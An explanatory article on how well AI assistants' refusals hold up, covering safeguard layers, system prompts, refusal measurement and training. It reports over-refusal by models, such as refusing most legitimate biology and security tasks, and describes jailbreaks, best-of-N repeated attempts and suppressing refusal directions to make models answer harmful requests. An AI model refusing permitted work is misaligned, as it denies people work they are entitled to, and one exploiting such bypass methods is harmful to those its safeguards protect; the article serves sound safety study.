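# How well AI assistants' refusals of harmful requests hold up, and how much system prompts and other settings protect

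## The layers between a harmful request and an answer, and how refusals are measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. That text includes material on fraud, weapons, drugs and self-harm, so a model can often give harmful help if nothing prevents it. Developers train their models to decline some requests and add further checks around the models. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to give the harmful help requested.

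These safeguards fail some of the time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. How often the safeguards fail, and which one prevents the most harm, dep ​end on which layers are in place and how testers count a failure.

### One request, layer by layer

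When someone asks a consumer assistant for a message that would trick pensioners into giving up their bank details, up to six layers affect the response.

The first layer is the user's account. The developer decides who may open one and on what terms, and the user supplies the personal details. What the developer knows about an account can change the model's answer. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, and to apply age-appropriate limits for users under 18. Vetting can also loosen the rules. Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards to security teams and life scientists who pass a verification programme, according to the product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*.

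Next, the software places a system prompt before the conversation. This is a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The developer writes it for its own app, and another business that builds a product on the model (an operator) writes it for that product.

An input filter, a separate classifier usually controlled by the developer, then checks the request for prohibited subjects. It can block the request or send it to another model. In most Claude applications, cybersecurity questions that trigger the filter on Fable 5.2 go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and biology questions go to Opus 5. A filter limited to those two subjects would let through a request for a message to defraud pensioners.

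The request then reaches the model. In safety training, the developer taught the model which requests to decline. This training changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so this layer is present wherever the model is used.

An output filter checks the answer on its way back. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) describes two designs. One checks the text as the model produces it and can stop it partway. The other waits for the whole answer and replaces it if necessary. The developer runs these filters in its own app, and operators can add their own.

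The last layer is review after the assistant has answered. Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and OpenAI lists "offline detection and threat disruption" alongside trained refusals and classifiers. Review can lead the provider to close the account or correct a filter, but it cannot take back an answer the user has already read.

Few products use all six layers in full. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University test of four consumer assistants that treats model, API and app separately, notes that every one of these controls is optional. The API, the interface through which developers reach a model, usually has fewer of them than the app. Companies also differ in which controls they apply. When the McGill team ran its tests, Google's API still applied a child-safety classifier, while OpenAI offered moderation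 as a separate service that developers had to add. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer has no control over a copy once it is downloaded.

| Layer | Consumer app | API | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | User login, sometimes with age limits | Developer or business account | None |
| System prompt | Written by the developer | Written by the operator, or absent | Written by whoever runs the model |
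| Input and output filters | The developer's full set | Often fewer, some of them optional | Only those the person running it adds |
| Safety training | Present | Present | Present, but open to alteration |
| Later review | By the developer | By the developer, depending on data terms | None by the developer |

### Two meanings of "configuration"

Whether system prompts and configuration are the main safeguard against harmful answers, as people often claim, depends on what "configuration" means, and specialists use the word differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the system prompt and the settings that control how a model selects words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses it for two whole releases, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards.

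In the narrow sense, configuration means the system prompt and product settings. In the broad sense, it also includes safety training, filters and access rules. The broad claim is hard to dispute because it covers nearly everything a provider does, but it doesn't help anyone decide which safeguard to strengthen. The narrow claim can be tested by keeping the model fixed, changing the system prompt and counting the harmful answers.

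Anthropic's figures show why people find the narrow claim plausible, and also why it may be too strong. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of single harmful requests. In the consumer app's configuration, which includes a system prompt, it did so for 99.53%. The failure rate was therefore about 5.3% without the prompt and 0.5% in the app, but the model already handled the great majority of requests without one. In June 2026, Anthropic also reported that prompt updates largely dealt with the previous generation of models' weaknesses on self-harm and child safety while it worked on correcting them in training.

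### How testers score refusals

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the model supplies the harmful content. An attempt may use a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. The rate depends on the test requests and the grader (the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful) as much as on the model.

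Some requests used to test refusals are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found that it included questions about how to succeed on adult dating apps and how subscription sites charge. Of the ten requests in the political category, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. Answering the harmless requests lowers a model's safety score, even though it is the correct behavior.

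Errors by the grader distort comparisons further. If a is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × a + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − a).

A comparison of two systems can be unfair even if the grader is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, each system fails on half of all requests, and the grader correctly judges 80% of each system's answers. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader misses more harmful answers from one system and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the other.

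**Over-refusal**, declining a harmless request, is the opposite error. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so the two rates should be considered together. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, offers a formal way to combine them. Over-refusal also depends heavily on which layers are running. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.01% for Claude Fable 5 on sensitive but legitimate questions, without a system prompt or production filters. With the filters on, *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments, and that the testing firm Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These tests also used different questions from Anthropic's, so the gap does not measure the effect of the filters alone. Anthropic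 has since reduced the number of false alarms.

A yes-or-no count also works badly for hedged compliance, where a response opens with a refusal or warning and then supplies the harmful content. Anthropic describes a case in which Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose and then went into detail about injecting more safely. The company's graders apply a deliberately strict standard, counting such answers as failures even when the response discourages drug use. In Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's 3,312 tests of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a yes-or-no count gave a 22.6% success rate, while a score that gave weight to partial leaks came to 52.7%. The second figure measures severity, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

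Other scales grade the quality of the answer. Steel and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a rubric that gives any refusal a zero and otherwise rates how convincing and how specific the response is, each from 1 to 5. They counted a response as a success only if both ratings were at least 4. This threshold excludes vague or useless answers, but a response that opens with a refusal and then answers anyway scores zero if the grader counts it as a refusal. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) argues for scoring refusal, warnings and helpfulness separately, since one answer can contain all three.

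Results also depend on the length of the exchange. On child safety, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gave harmless responses to 99.90% of single harmful requests, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of test conversations (plus or minus 6 points). Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because a single lapse fails the whole conversation. Tests of single requests don't cover users who persist. Steel and colleagues point out that their conversation tests simulate a determined user with some knowledge of how to overcome resistance, and provide little evidence about someone who simply asks.

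#### Human and AI graders

Large tests produce thousands of answers, so researchers commonly have another AI model grade them. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight AI graders the same 900 answers and the same four labels: refusal, evasive, compliant and gibberish. Depending on the grader, the share labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, and the share labelled anything other than refusal ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%.

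Most of the spread in measured compliance came from three small graders, which tended to label harmful answers "evasive". Without them, the highest compliance figure on the first set of answers was about twice the lowest, instead of 25 times. On a second set of 900 answers, one of the three labelled none of the answers compliant and still agreed with the reference grader 78% of the time. Most of that set was clear refusals, so a grader could miss every harmful answer and still appear reliable.

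Human graders are slower and more expensive than AI graders, and their labels aren't definitive either. In Bin Safi's study, people judged 27.1% of the first set compliant, after weighting, while the reference AI grader judged 16.5% of the same items compliant. The human estimate rests on 99 rated answers. Two people who labelled the same 40 answers agreed on 85% of them. Bin Safi recommends that researchers publish the number of answers under each label, which takes no extra work and shows when a label was never used.

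#### Expert hours

When systems refuse nearly every harmful request, attack success rates are close to zero and no longer distinguish one system from another. Testers then report how long experts take to find a jailbreak, especially a universal one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also reports its work in hours. The firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 on cybersecurity tasks and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and obtained no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

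Hours of testing are easy to understand but hard to compare, because they depend on the testers' skill, their tools and what the developer told them beforehand. A search that finds nothing also gives only a lower limit on the time needed. Testers who found no universal jailbreak in 74 hours might still have found one with more time.

### What repeated attempts do to a low failure rate

A person who gets a refusal can try again. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

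1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 0.36, which leaves about a 64% chance of at least one success. With a 1% success rate and 392 attempts, that chance is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a published comparison that credited one attack method with 89% success and another with 31% on the same model. The 89% figure was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% figure was based on a single response.

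The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success each time, which isn't true of real requests. If two of 100 harmful requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, the average success rate is again 2%, but after 50 rounds the attacker still has answers to only two requests.

Measurements fall between these extremes. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took 65 requests that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, reworded each 25 times and classified the responses by hand. The models, both older ones from OpenAI, gave full or partial help in 4.37% and 5.28% of attempts, respectively. If all attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the models would have helped at least once with about 67% and 74% of the requests. They actually did so with 27.7% and 31.8%, because their willingness to help varied with the kind of request.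 GPT-4o helped in 16% of attempts to get ransom-note text and GPT-4.1 in 24%, but neither ever helped with malware code.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build this variation into the calculation. They let each request have its own chance of success and describe the spread of those chances with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the expected share of requests that succeed at least once is approximately

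1 − C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, and the total then rises slowly. With α = 0.1 and β = 4.9, for instance, the average chance per attempt is again 2%, but only about 22% of requests succeed within 50 attempts, against 64% under the simple formula.

A single-attempt score therefore can't show which attacks or defences work best when an attacker keeps trying. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests against GPT-4.1-mini, the method with the lower success rate on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. Their approach also reduces the number of attempts a long test needs. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

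Attempts also affect one another. An attacker learns from each refusal, which can raise the chance of success next time. Anthropic accounts for this in one of its cybersecurity tests by giving an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the model and showing it which ones the safeguards blocked. But a run of suspicious requests can also get an account flagged, and GPT-6 Astra refuses more often for flagged users. Someone running a downloaded model at home has no provider watching and can repeat a request as often as the hardware allows.

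## How training teaches a model to refuse

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. This produces a base model, which continues a request the way similar text usually continues, which may be with an answer, another question or occasionally a refusal. Developers teach the model to refuse consistently during post-training, a series of shorter stages that turn the base model into an assistant.

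### Examples, ratings and written principles

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests, pair each with a good answer and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. For safety, they include harmful requests paired with refusals, and they don't need many. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained several small base models on a mix of 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B complied with at most 8% of plainly harmful requests in every version of the experiment.

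Examples show the model a good answer but not how much worse the alternatives are, so training also uses preference ratings. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices and scores new answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers more often. If raters prefer refusals to harmful answers, the assistant refuses harmful requests more often. If they also mark down needless refusals, it refuses harmless requests less often. The balance is hard to get right, because too much weight on harmlessness causes over-refusal and too much on helpfulness leads the assistant to give dangerous details.

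Human ratings are slow to collect and don't state the raters' reasons. Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces much of the human rating of harmfulness with a written list of principles. A model drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. Then a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and the developer uses its choices to train the reward model. A developer can change a rule by editing the text and generating new data, but any consistent error in the model's comparisons also enters the training.

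In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the training data, but the model need not refer to them when it answers a user. OpenAI went further with deliberative alignment, the method behind its reasoning models o1 and o3, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how it produces training examples:

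1. OpenAI assigns each request to a safety category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and adds that category's written policy to the request.
2. A reasoning model consults the policy, reasons about the request and answers it.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, discards examples with unsafe answers.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the request and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it.

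The final examples leave out the policy but keep the reasoning that refers to it, so the model learns to recall the rules and apply them. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for complying or refusing correctly.

### From refusals to safe completions

When a model is trained to either comply or refuse, its response depends heavily on how a request sounds. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material, but flatly refused a request for the same details that sounded slightly more suspicious. The problem is worst for dual-use subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be harmless but a detailed one dangerous.

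OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. Safe-completion training grades the answer instead of the request. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a polite refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. In reinforcement learning, two reward models each score the response between 0 and 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), and the reward is their product:

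r = h × s.

Full instructions for something dangerous might score h = 1 for helpfulness and s = 0 for safety, for a reward of h × s = 0. A flat refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe general explanation with h = 0.6 would earn 0.6. The model therefore gains by finding the most useful answer the policy allows. Multiplying the scores also permits some trade-offs, since a fully helpful answer with a minor violation (s = 0.8) would earn 0.8, more than the safe explanation.

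OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The earlier rule depended on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions, and the new one depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For instance, the model may now give a broad overview of common car-theft methods. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

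Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, to isolate the effect of safe-completion training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models' answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. In automated grading of answers to about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT traffic, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests but slightly reduced it on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing. OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably less severe, as one would expect from a reward that tolerates minor violations.

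The released models showed larger differences. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, although the two also differ in architecture, data and general ability. On 620 biology requests, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The gains in helpfulness call for some caution because the scale runs from 1 to 4 and gives a flat refusal a 1. A model that learns to offer alternatives will therefore score higher on malicious requests almost by definition.

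OpenAI still uses this approach. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow, whereas older tests counted refusals. OpenAI also trains the model to reason about those policies and to resist attacks that other AI models generate. Anthropic uses post-training to bring Claude's behavior into line with a published constitution, which sets out the values the company wants the model to have. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, paid workers contribute by choosing between answers, evaluating safety and trying to provoke failures.

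### The training objective

Reinforcement learning for language models commonly maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a request and y is an answer. The starting model, π₀, and the model in training, π, each assign a probability to every possible answer. The reward r(x, y) is the score for giving answer y to request x, and E is the average over requests and over the answers that π produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the old one:

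KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))].

The penalty is zero when the two models behave identically and grows when the new model favours answers that the old one rarely gave. The number β sets how strong the penalty is. Without it, a model can start producing strange text that happens to score well with the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used an objective of this type in 2022 to train an early instruction-following model.

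The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward.

Suppose the starting model answers a harmful request with accurate instructions 40% of the time, gives garbled instructions 20% of the time and refuses 40% of the time. A refusal earns a reward of 1, both kinds of instructions earn 0, and β is 0.2. The factor for a refusal is exp(5), or about 148. After training, the model refuses 99% of the time, gives accurate instructions 0.67% of the time and garbled ones 0.33%.

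Harmful answers have become rare, but accurate instructions are still twice as probable as garbled ones. Both earned the same reward, so the training did not push the model to get worse at telling them apart. The probability of a harmful answer never reaches zero. Halving β to 0.1 would reduce it to about 0.007%, but the trained model would differ more from the starting model.

#### Why the knowledge remains

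Real training only approximates this solution, and the equation describes the probability of answers, not what the weights store. It shows that refusal training can work without erasing knowledge. Erasing it would also make the model worse at harmless tasks, since the chemistry in a dangerous answer overlaps with the chemistry in a student's homework. To build a model without certain knowledge, a developer has to use another method, such as leaving the material out of pretraining.

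In OpenAI's pyrotechnics example, o3 refused to give information but supplied it when the wording of the request changed, so the weights that produced the refusal also contained the information.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked how OLMo-3-7B represents moral content over the course of training. OLMo-3-7B is an open model whose developer, Ai2, publishes saved versions from each stage. At all 25 stages examined, a simple classifier could separate moral from neutral content in the model's internal activity with 100% accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning changed how the model represented that content, and preference training and reinforcement learning then had little further effect. When Reblitz-Richardson suppressed the internal signal for refusal, the refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while performance on moral judgment barely changed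 (0.73 against 0.75).

The experiment concerned moral understanding, so it supports the argument about dangerous technical knowledge only by analogy. Models that give detailed harmful answers once someone has removed their refusals are more direct evidence.

### The first words of an answer

If every continuation of an opening receives the same low reward, the solution to the training objective makes that opening less likely but does not change how likely each continuation is once an answer has begun that way. A model can therefore meet the objective by changing little more than how its answers begin.

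According to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026), Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens, the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time. A short refusal at the start was enough to change everything that followed. Researchers call this shallow safety alignment. It explains how a few hundred examples can change behavior so much, and why the change can be fragile, since the model has had little practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful answer. Later researchers trained models on examples that begin with a harmful answer and switch to a refusal partway through.

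Kim and Kim studied how the opening of a refusal affects over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. Most safety training examples begin with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then give reasons. They kept the requests and reasons as similar as possible and moved the stock sentence to the middle or end, or removed it. They then tested the trained models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo.

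| Training answers | Llama: harmless requests answered | Llama: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests answered | Mistral: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal first, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Refusal in the middle | 58% | 3% | 57% | 2% |
| Refusal at the end | 60% | 4% | 60% | 2% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
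| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

*Harmless requests come from the XSTest-Safe set and harmful ones from MaliciousInstruct.*

Moving the refusal from the start to the end raised the share of harmless requests that Llama answered from 39% to 60%. Removing the refusal raised the share to 71%, and giving reasons that named the requested act raised it further. Kim and Kim describe the loss of safety as rare. It was small in absolute terms, but Llama's compliance with harmful requests in this set tripled, from 2% to 6%. On a second set of harmful requests, compliance stayed at 2%, and on four collections of jailbreaks it averaged 20% with reasons only and 21% with the refusal first.

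Training on responses that open with a stock refusal seems to teach the model to react to individual words. Kim and Kim checked which part of each harmless request most influenced Llama's response. After training on reasons alone, the most influential part was a meaningful part of the request in 78 of 79 cases. After training with the refusal first, it was a meaningful part in seven cases and an isolated risky word in 48.

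Repetition accounts for some of the effect. A fixed, friendly opening ("Thank you for asking!") in front of the reasons also left Llama answering only 44% of the harmless requests, while using 15 different wordings of the refusal raised the share to 55%. In another test, the researchers trained each model with the refusal attached only to requests that contained one chosen word, such as "steal" or "shoot". Each model then answered fewer harmless requests containing its chosen word. The drops were modest, between 6 and 24 percentage points on 50 requests per word. The largest is hard to interpret because answers to requests with "money" fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but also fell to 42% when any of the other words was chosen.

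All the models in these experiments were small, and OpenAI and Anthropic train theirs on far more varied data. Safe-completion training may avoid part of the problem, because it rewards explanations and alternatives and gives very little reward for a stock refusal alone.

### What refusal looks like inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across those numbers that becomes stronger when the concept is present. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

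In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations controlled refusal. Suppressing it made models answer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeats the experiment. Suppressing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, which confirmed that one direction has a large effect. The model refused no harmless requests before or after. The activations for wrongly refused requests lay among those for requests that the model answered, which suggests that over-refusal isn't simply a weaker form of the same signal.

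#### More than one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues later found that many directions, rather than a single one, can each control refusal (2025), according to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues measured directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. These included refusals to help with crime, admissions that a task was beyond the model and responses to incomplete questions. In Gemma, the similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly distinct.

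Strengthening any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. At the strength reported for Gemma, each direction made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests. The wording of the refusals varied. One direction produced remarks about being an AI, another legal disclaimers, and a third short expressions of confusion.

Joad and colleagues suppressed each direction on a common set of harmful requests that the models had refused. In 27 of 33 combinations of model and direction, this reversed less than a quarter of the refusals. Suppressing a component shared by all 11 directions reversed between 69.5% and 87.1% of the refusals, depending on the model. Refusal in these models therefore appears to have a common core and more specialised parts.

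Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. Each set had one unanswerable question, one unsafe question, and two ordinary questions that resembled them. In six models, the directions for "I don't know" and "I won't help" had a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

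The difference between the two kinds of refusal became pronounced only in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. They kept only questions on which all six models behaved as intended, which favours clear results, so the pattern might be less clear for borderline requests.

#### Recognising harm and refusing it

Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent the recognition of harm and the refusal itself along different directions. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the internal signal for harm remained, so a model may have detected the harm even when a jailbreak succeeds. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in Llama-3.1-8B, where the two directions diverge most in the late layers, and finds a similar structure across five model families. It proposes training models so that the two signals move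 together.

Reblitz-Richardson tested what information refusal depends on in OLMo-3 by swapping parts of the model's internal activity between 42 matched pairs of requests and measuring how much the tendency to refuse changed. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the model's representation of moral content. Within that representation, refusal depended on a narrow signal for harm, while moral judgments drew on much more of it. This would help explain why someone can suppress refusal without damaging the model's understanding. But refusal in Llama-3.1-8B drew on moral content broadly, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the chain of thought could turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse.

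Researchers also disagree about whether safety training creates refusal or strengthens something already present. Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that base models refuse many harmful requests, and that refusal directions from trained assistants also work in base models. They concluded that training amplifies an existing mechanism. Reblitz-Richardson found a similarity of only 0.155 between OLMo-3's final refusal direction and its nearest equivalent in the base model. That is about twice the level expected by chance, but the corresponding figure for moral content at the end of pretraining was 0.999. Both findings can be true if pretraining supplies examples of refusing and post-training builds a new, more reliable trigger for it. The similarity figure comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, so it may not hold for larger ones.

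### Training compared with a system prompt

An operator who writes a careless system prompt, or none, still gets most of the protection of safety training, as Fable 5.1's results without a prompt showed. Someone running an open-weight model can simply leave out the system prompt, but has to do extra work to remove trained refusals.

Training can also cover far more situations than a set of instructions. A system prompt states a rule, which the model must apply to cases the prompt's author may not have foreseen. Reinforcement learning can test the model on many thousands of requests, including deliberate attacks, and penalise serious violations more than minor ones. OpenAI credits new training techniques for raising the refusal rate on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The system card warns that OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests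 use prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so such comparisons can exaggerate progress. To check that Astra had learned more than the attacks it trained on, the company took half the prompts in those tests from an attacking model that had supplied no training data.

Training and system prompts also work together. Astra's limits for users under 18, for example, come from post-training and cover subjects such as eating disorders, dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. The product only has to indicate that the user is probably a teenager for the model to apply them. System prompts also depend on training for their influence, because training teaches the model to give the prompt priority over a user's instructions. The prompt's main advantage is that a developer can change it quickly, without retraining the model.

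Training generalises unevenly because it works from a sample. The model learns to separate the harmful requests in that sample from the harmless ones, but it may rely on a feature that fails elsewhere, such as an alarming word or a suspicious tone. Refusals can also vary by language. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that the middle layers of a multilingual model discard much of the information about which language the user is writing in. A classifier could identify the language with 99.6% accuracy from the first layer but only 40% from the eleventh, where guessing would give 17%. The middle layers detected harm in much the same way across languages. The change that produced a refusal came later and was almost unrelated to the harm signal, with a similarity of at most 0.10. The model could therefore detect harm in every language tested and still refuse more reliably in some than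 in others.

A new model does not always improve on earlier ones. Without the consumer app's system prompt, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5.

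## What system prompts and operator settings change

Safety training gives a model a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, and a system prompt adjusts that tendency for one product. A prompt can protect users only if the model follows it. Even then, it may make the model more likely to refuse requests of every kind instead of better at recognising harmful ones.

### What the published prompts contain

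Most companies keep their system prompts private. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that in mid-2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none for their leading models. Meta and DeepSeek did not disclose the prompts on the services they hosted, according to the same report. Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing those for its assistant Grok in May 2025.

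The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is roughly 4,000 words long. A little over a third of the text concerns harm to people, mostly mental health and child safety. Two sentences, about 1% of the text, concern weapons, while the rules against copying lyrics, artwork and characters are more than ten times as long. The rest covers Anthropic's products, tone, formatting, political balance and the model's knowledge cutoff.

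The rules on harm are detailed. When someone has thoughts of suicide, Claude must not list methods, even to explain what to put out of reach. If a user shows signs of an eating disorder, Claude must not give diet or exercise targets. On illegal drugs, it should explain overdose signs and dangerous interactions but give no instructions on dosing. It must refuse to work on malware, even for teaching.

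Some of these rules appear to correct weaknesses that Anthropic found in testing. In tests without a system prompt, for instance, questions about illegal drugs accounted for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests. The software developer Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* and found that the paragraph on drug doses was new.

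The November prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has a longer passage on weapons, covering conventional weapons as well as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Under it, Claude must judge the conversation as a whole rather than each message separately. The same prompt also limits refusals to cases where helping would create a concrete, specific risk of serious harm.

xAI's published prompts give a different impression. techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* highlights a line about attitude, in which xAI told Grok to be "extremely skeptical".

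Even the published prompts are incomplete. They leave out the instructions Anthropic adds for the tools and features a user has switched on, such as memory and web search. Willison noticed the omission when Fable 5.1 described rules for ending abusive conversations that he couldn't find in its published prompt. Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code, its coding product, or Claude Cowork, its office-work product.

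### Who may change what

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic's constitution both rank the parties that can instruct a model, with the provider first, then the operator, then the user.

OpenAI (2025) wants its models to obey operators and users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe completion. Every rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority. OpenAI sets the root rules, which apply everywhere and which no system prompt can change, and the system-level rules, which it can vary between products. Operators can change the defaults below these, and users can change some of them too. In OpenAI's examples, a model should refuse to help make a bomb even if the user insists, but it can generally drop its default against abuse if the user asks to be roasted.

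Anthropic's constitution gives operators similar freedom. An operator can limit Claude to certain tasks, such as answering questions about cooking, or expand what it does within Anthropic's policies, such as by telling it to trust what users say about their occupation. But an operator can't turn Claude against its users. Claude should still direct someone to emergency services when a life is at risk, and it shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

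The constitution also contains hard constraints that no instruction can override. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them bans meaningful help with bioweapons attacks. Anthropic reserves such rules for especially high-stakes behavior and leaves most other decisions to the model's judgment, because fixed rules are predictable and easy to test but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw.

Claude should scrutinize instructions to loosen its behavior more closely than instructions to be careful. Anthropic applies this principle in its published prompts to reminders, which are short texts it may add to a conversation when a filter detects a problem or the conversation grows long. Anthropic promises that these reminders never reduce Claude's restrictions, so Claude should be wary of text in a user's message that claims to come from Anthropic and asks for less caution.

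Both documents call for the model to refuse the most dangerous requests under any system prompt, so the prompt should matter least for those requests. Test results don't fully match that design. In Anthropic's long test conversations with Fable 5.1, the app's system prompt improved behavior in every area, and Anthropic listed biological weapons among the three where it helped most, along with child safety and self-harm.

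### Training a model to follow the order

A language model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one text with markers between them, so training has to establish which takes priority.

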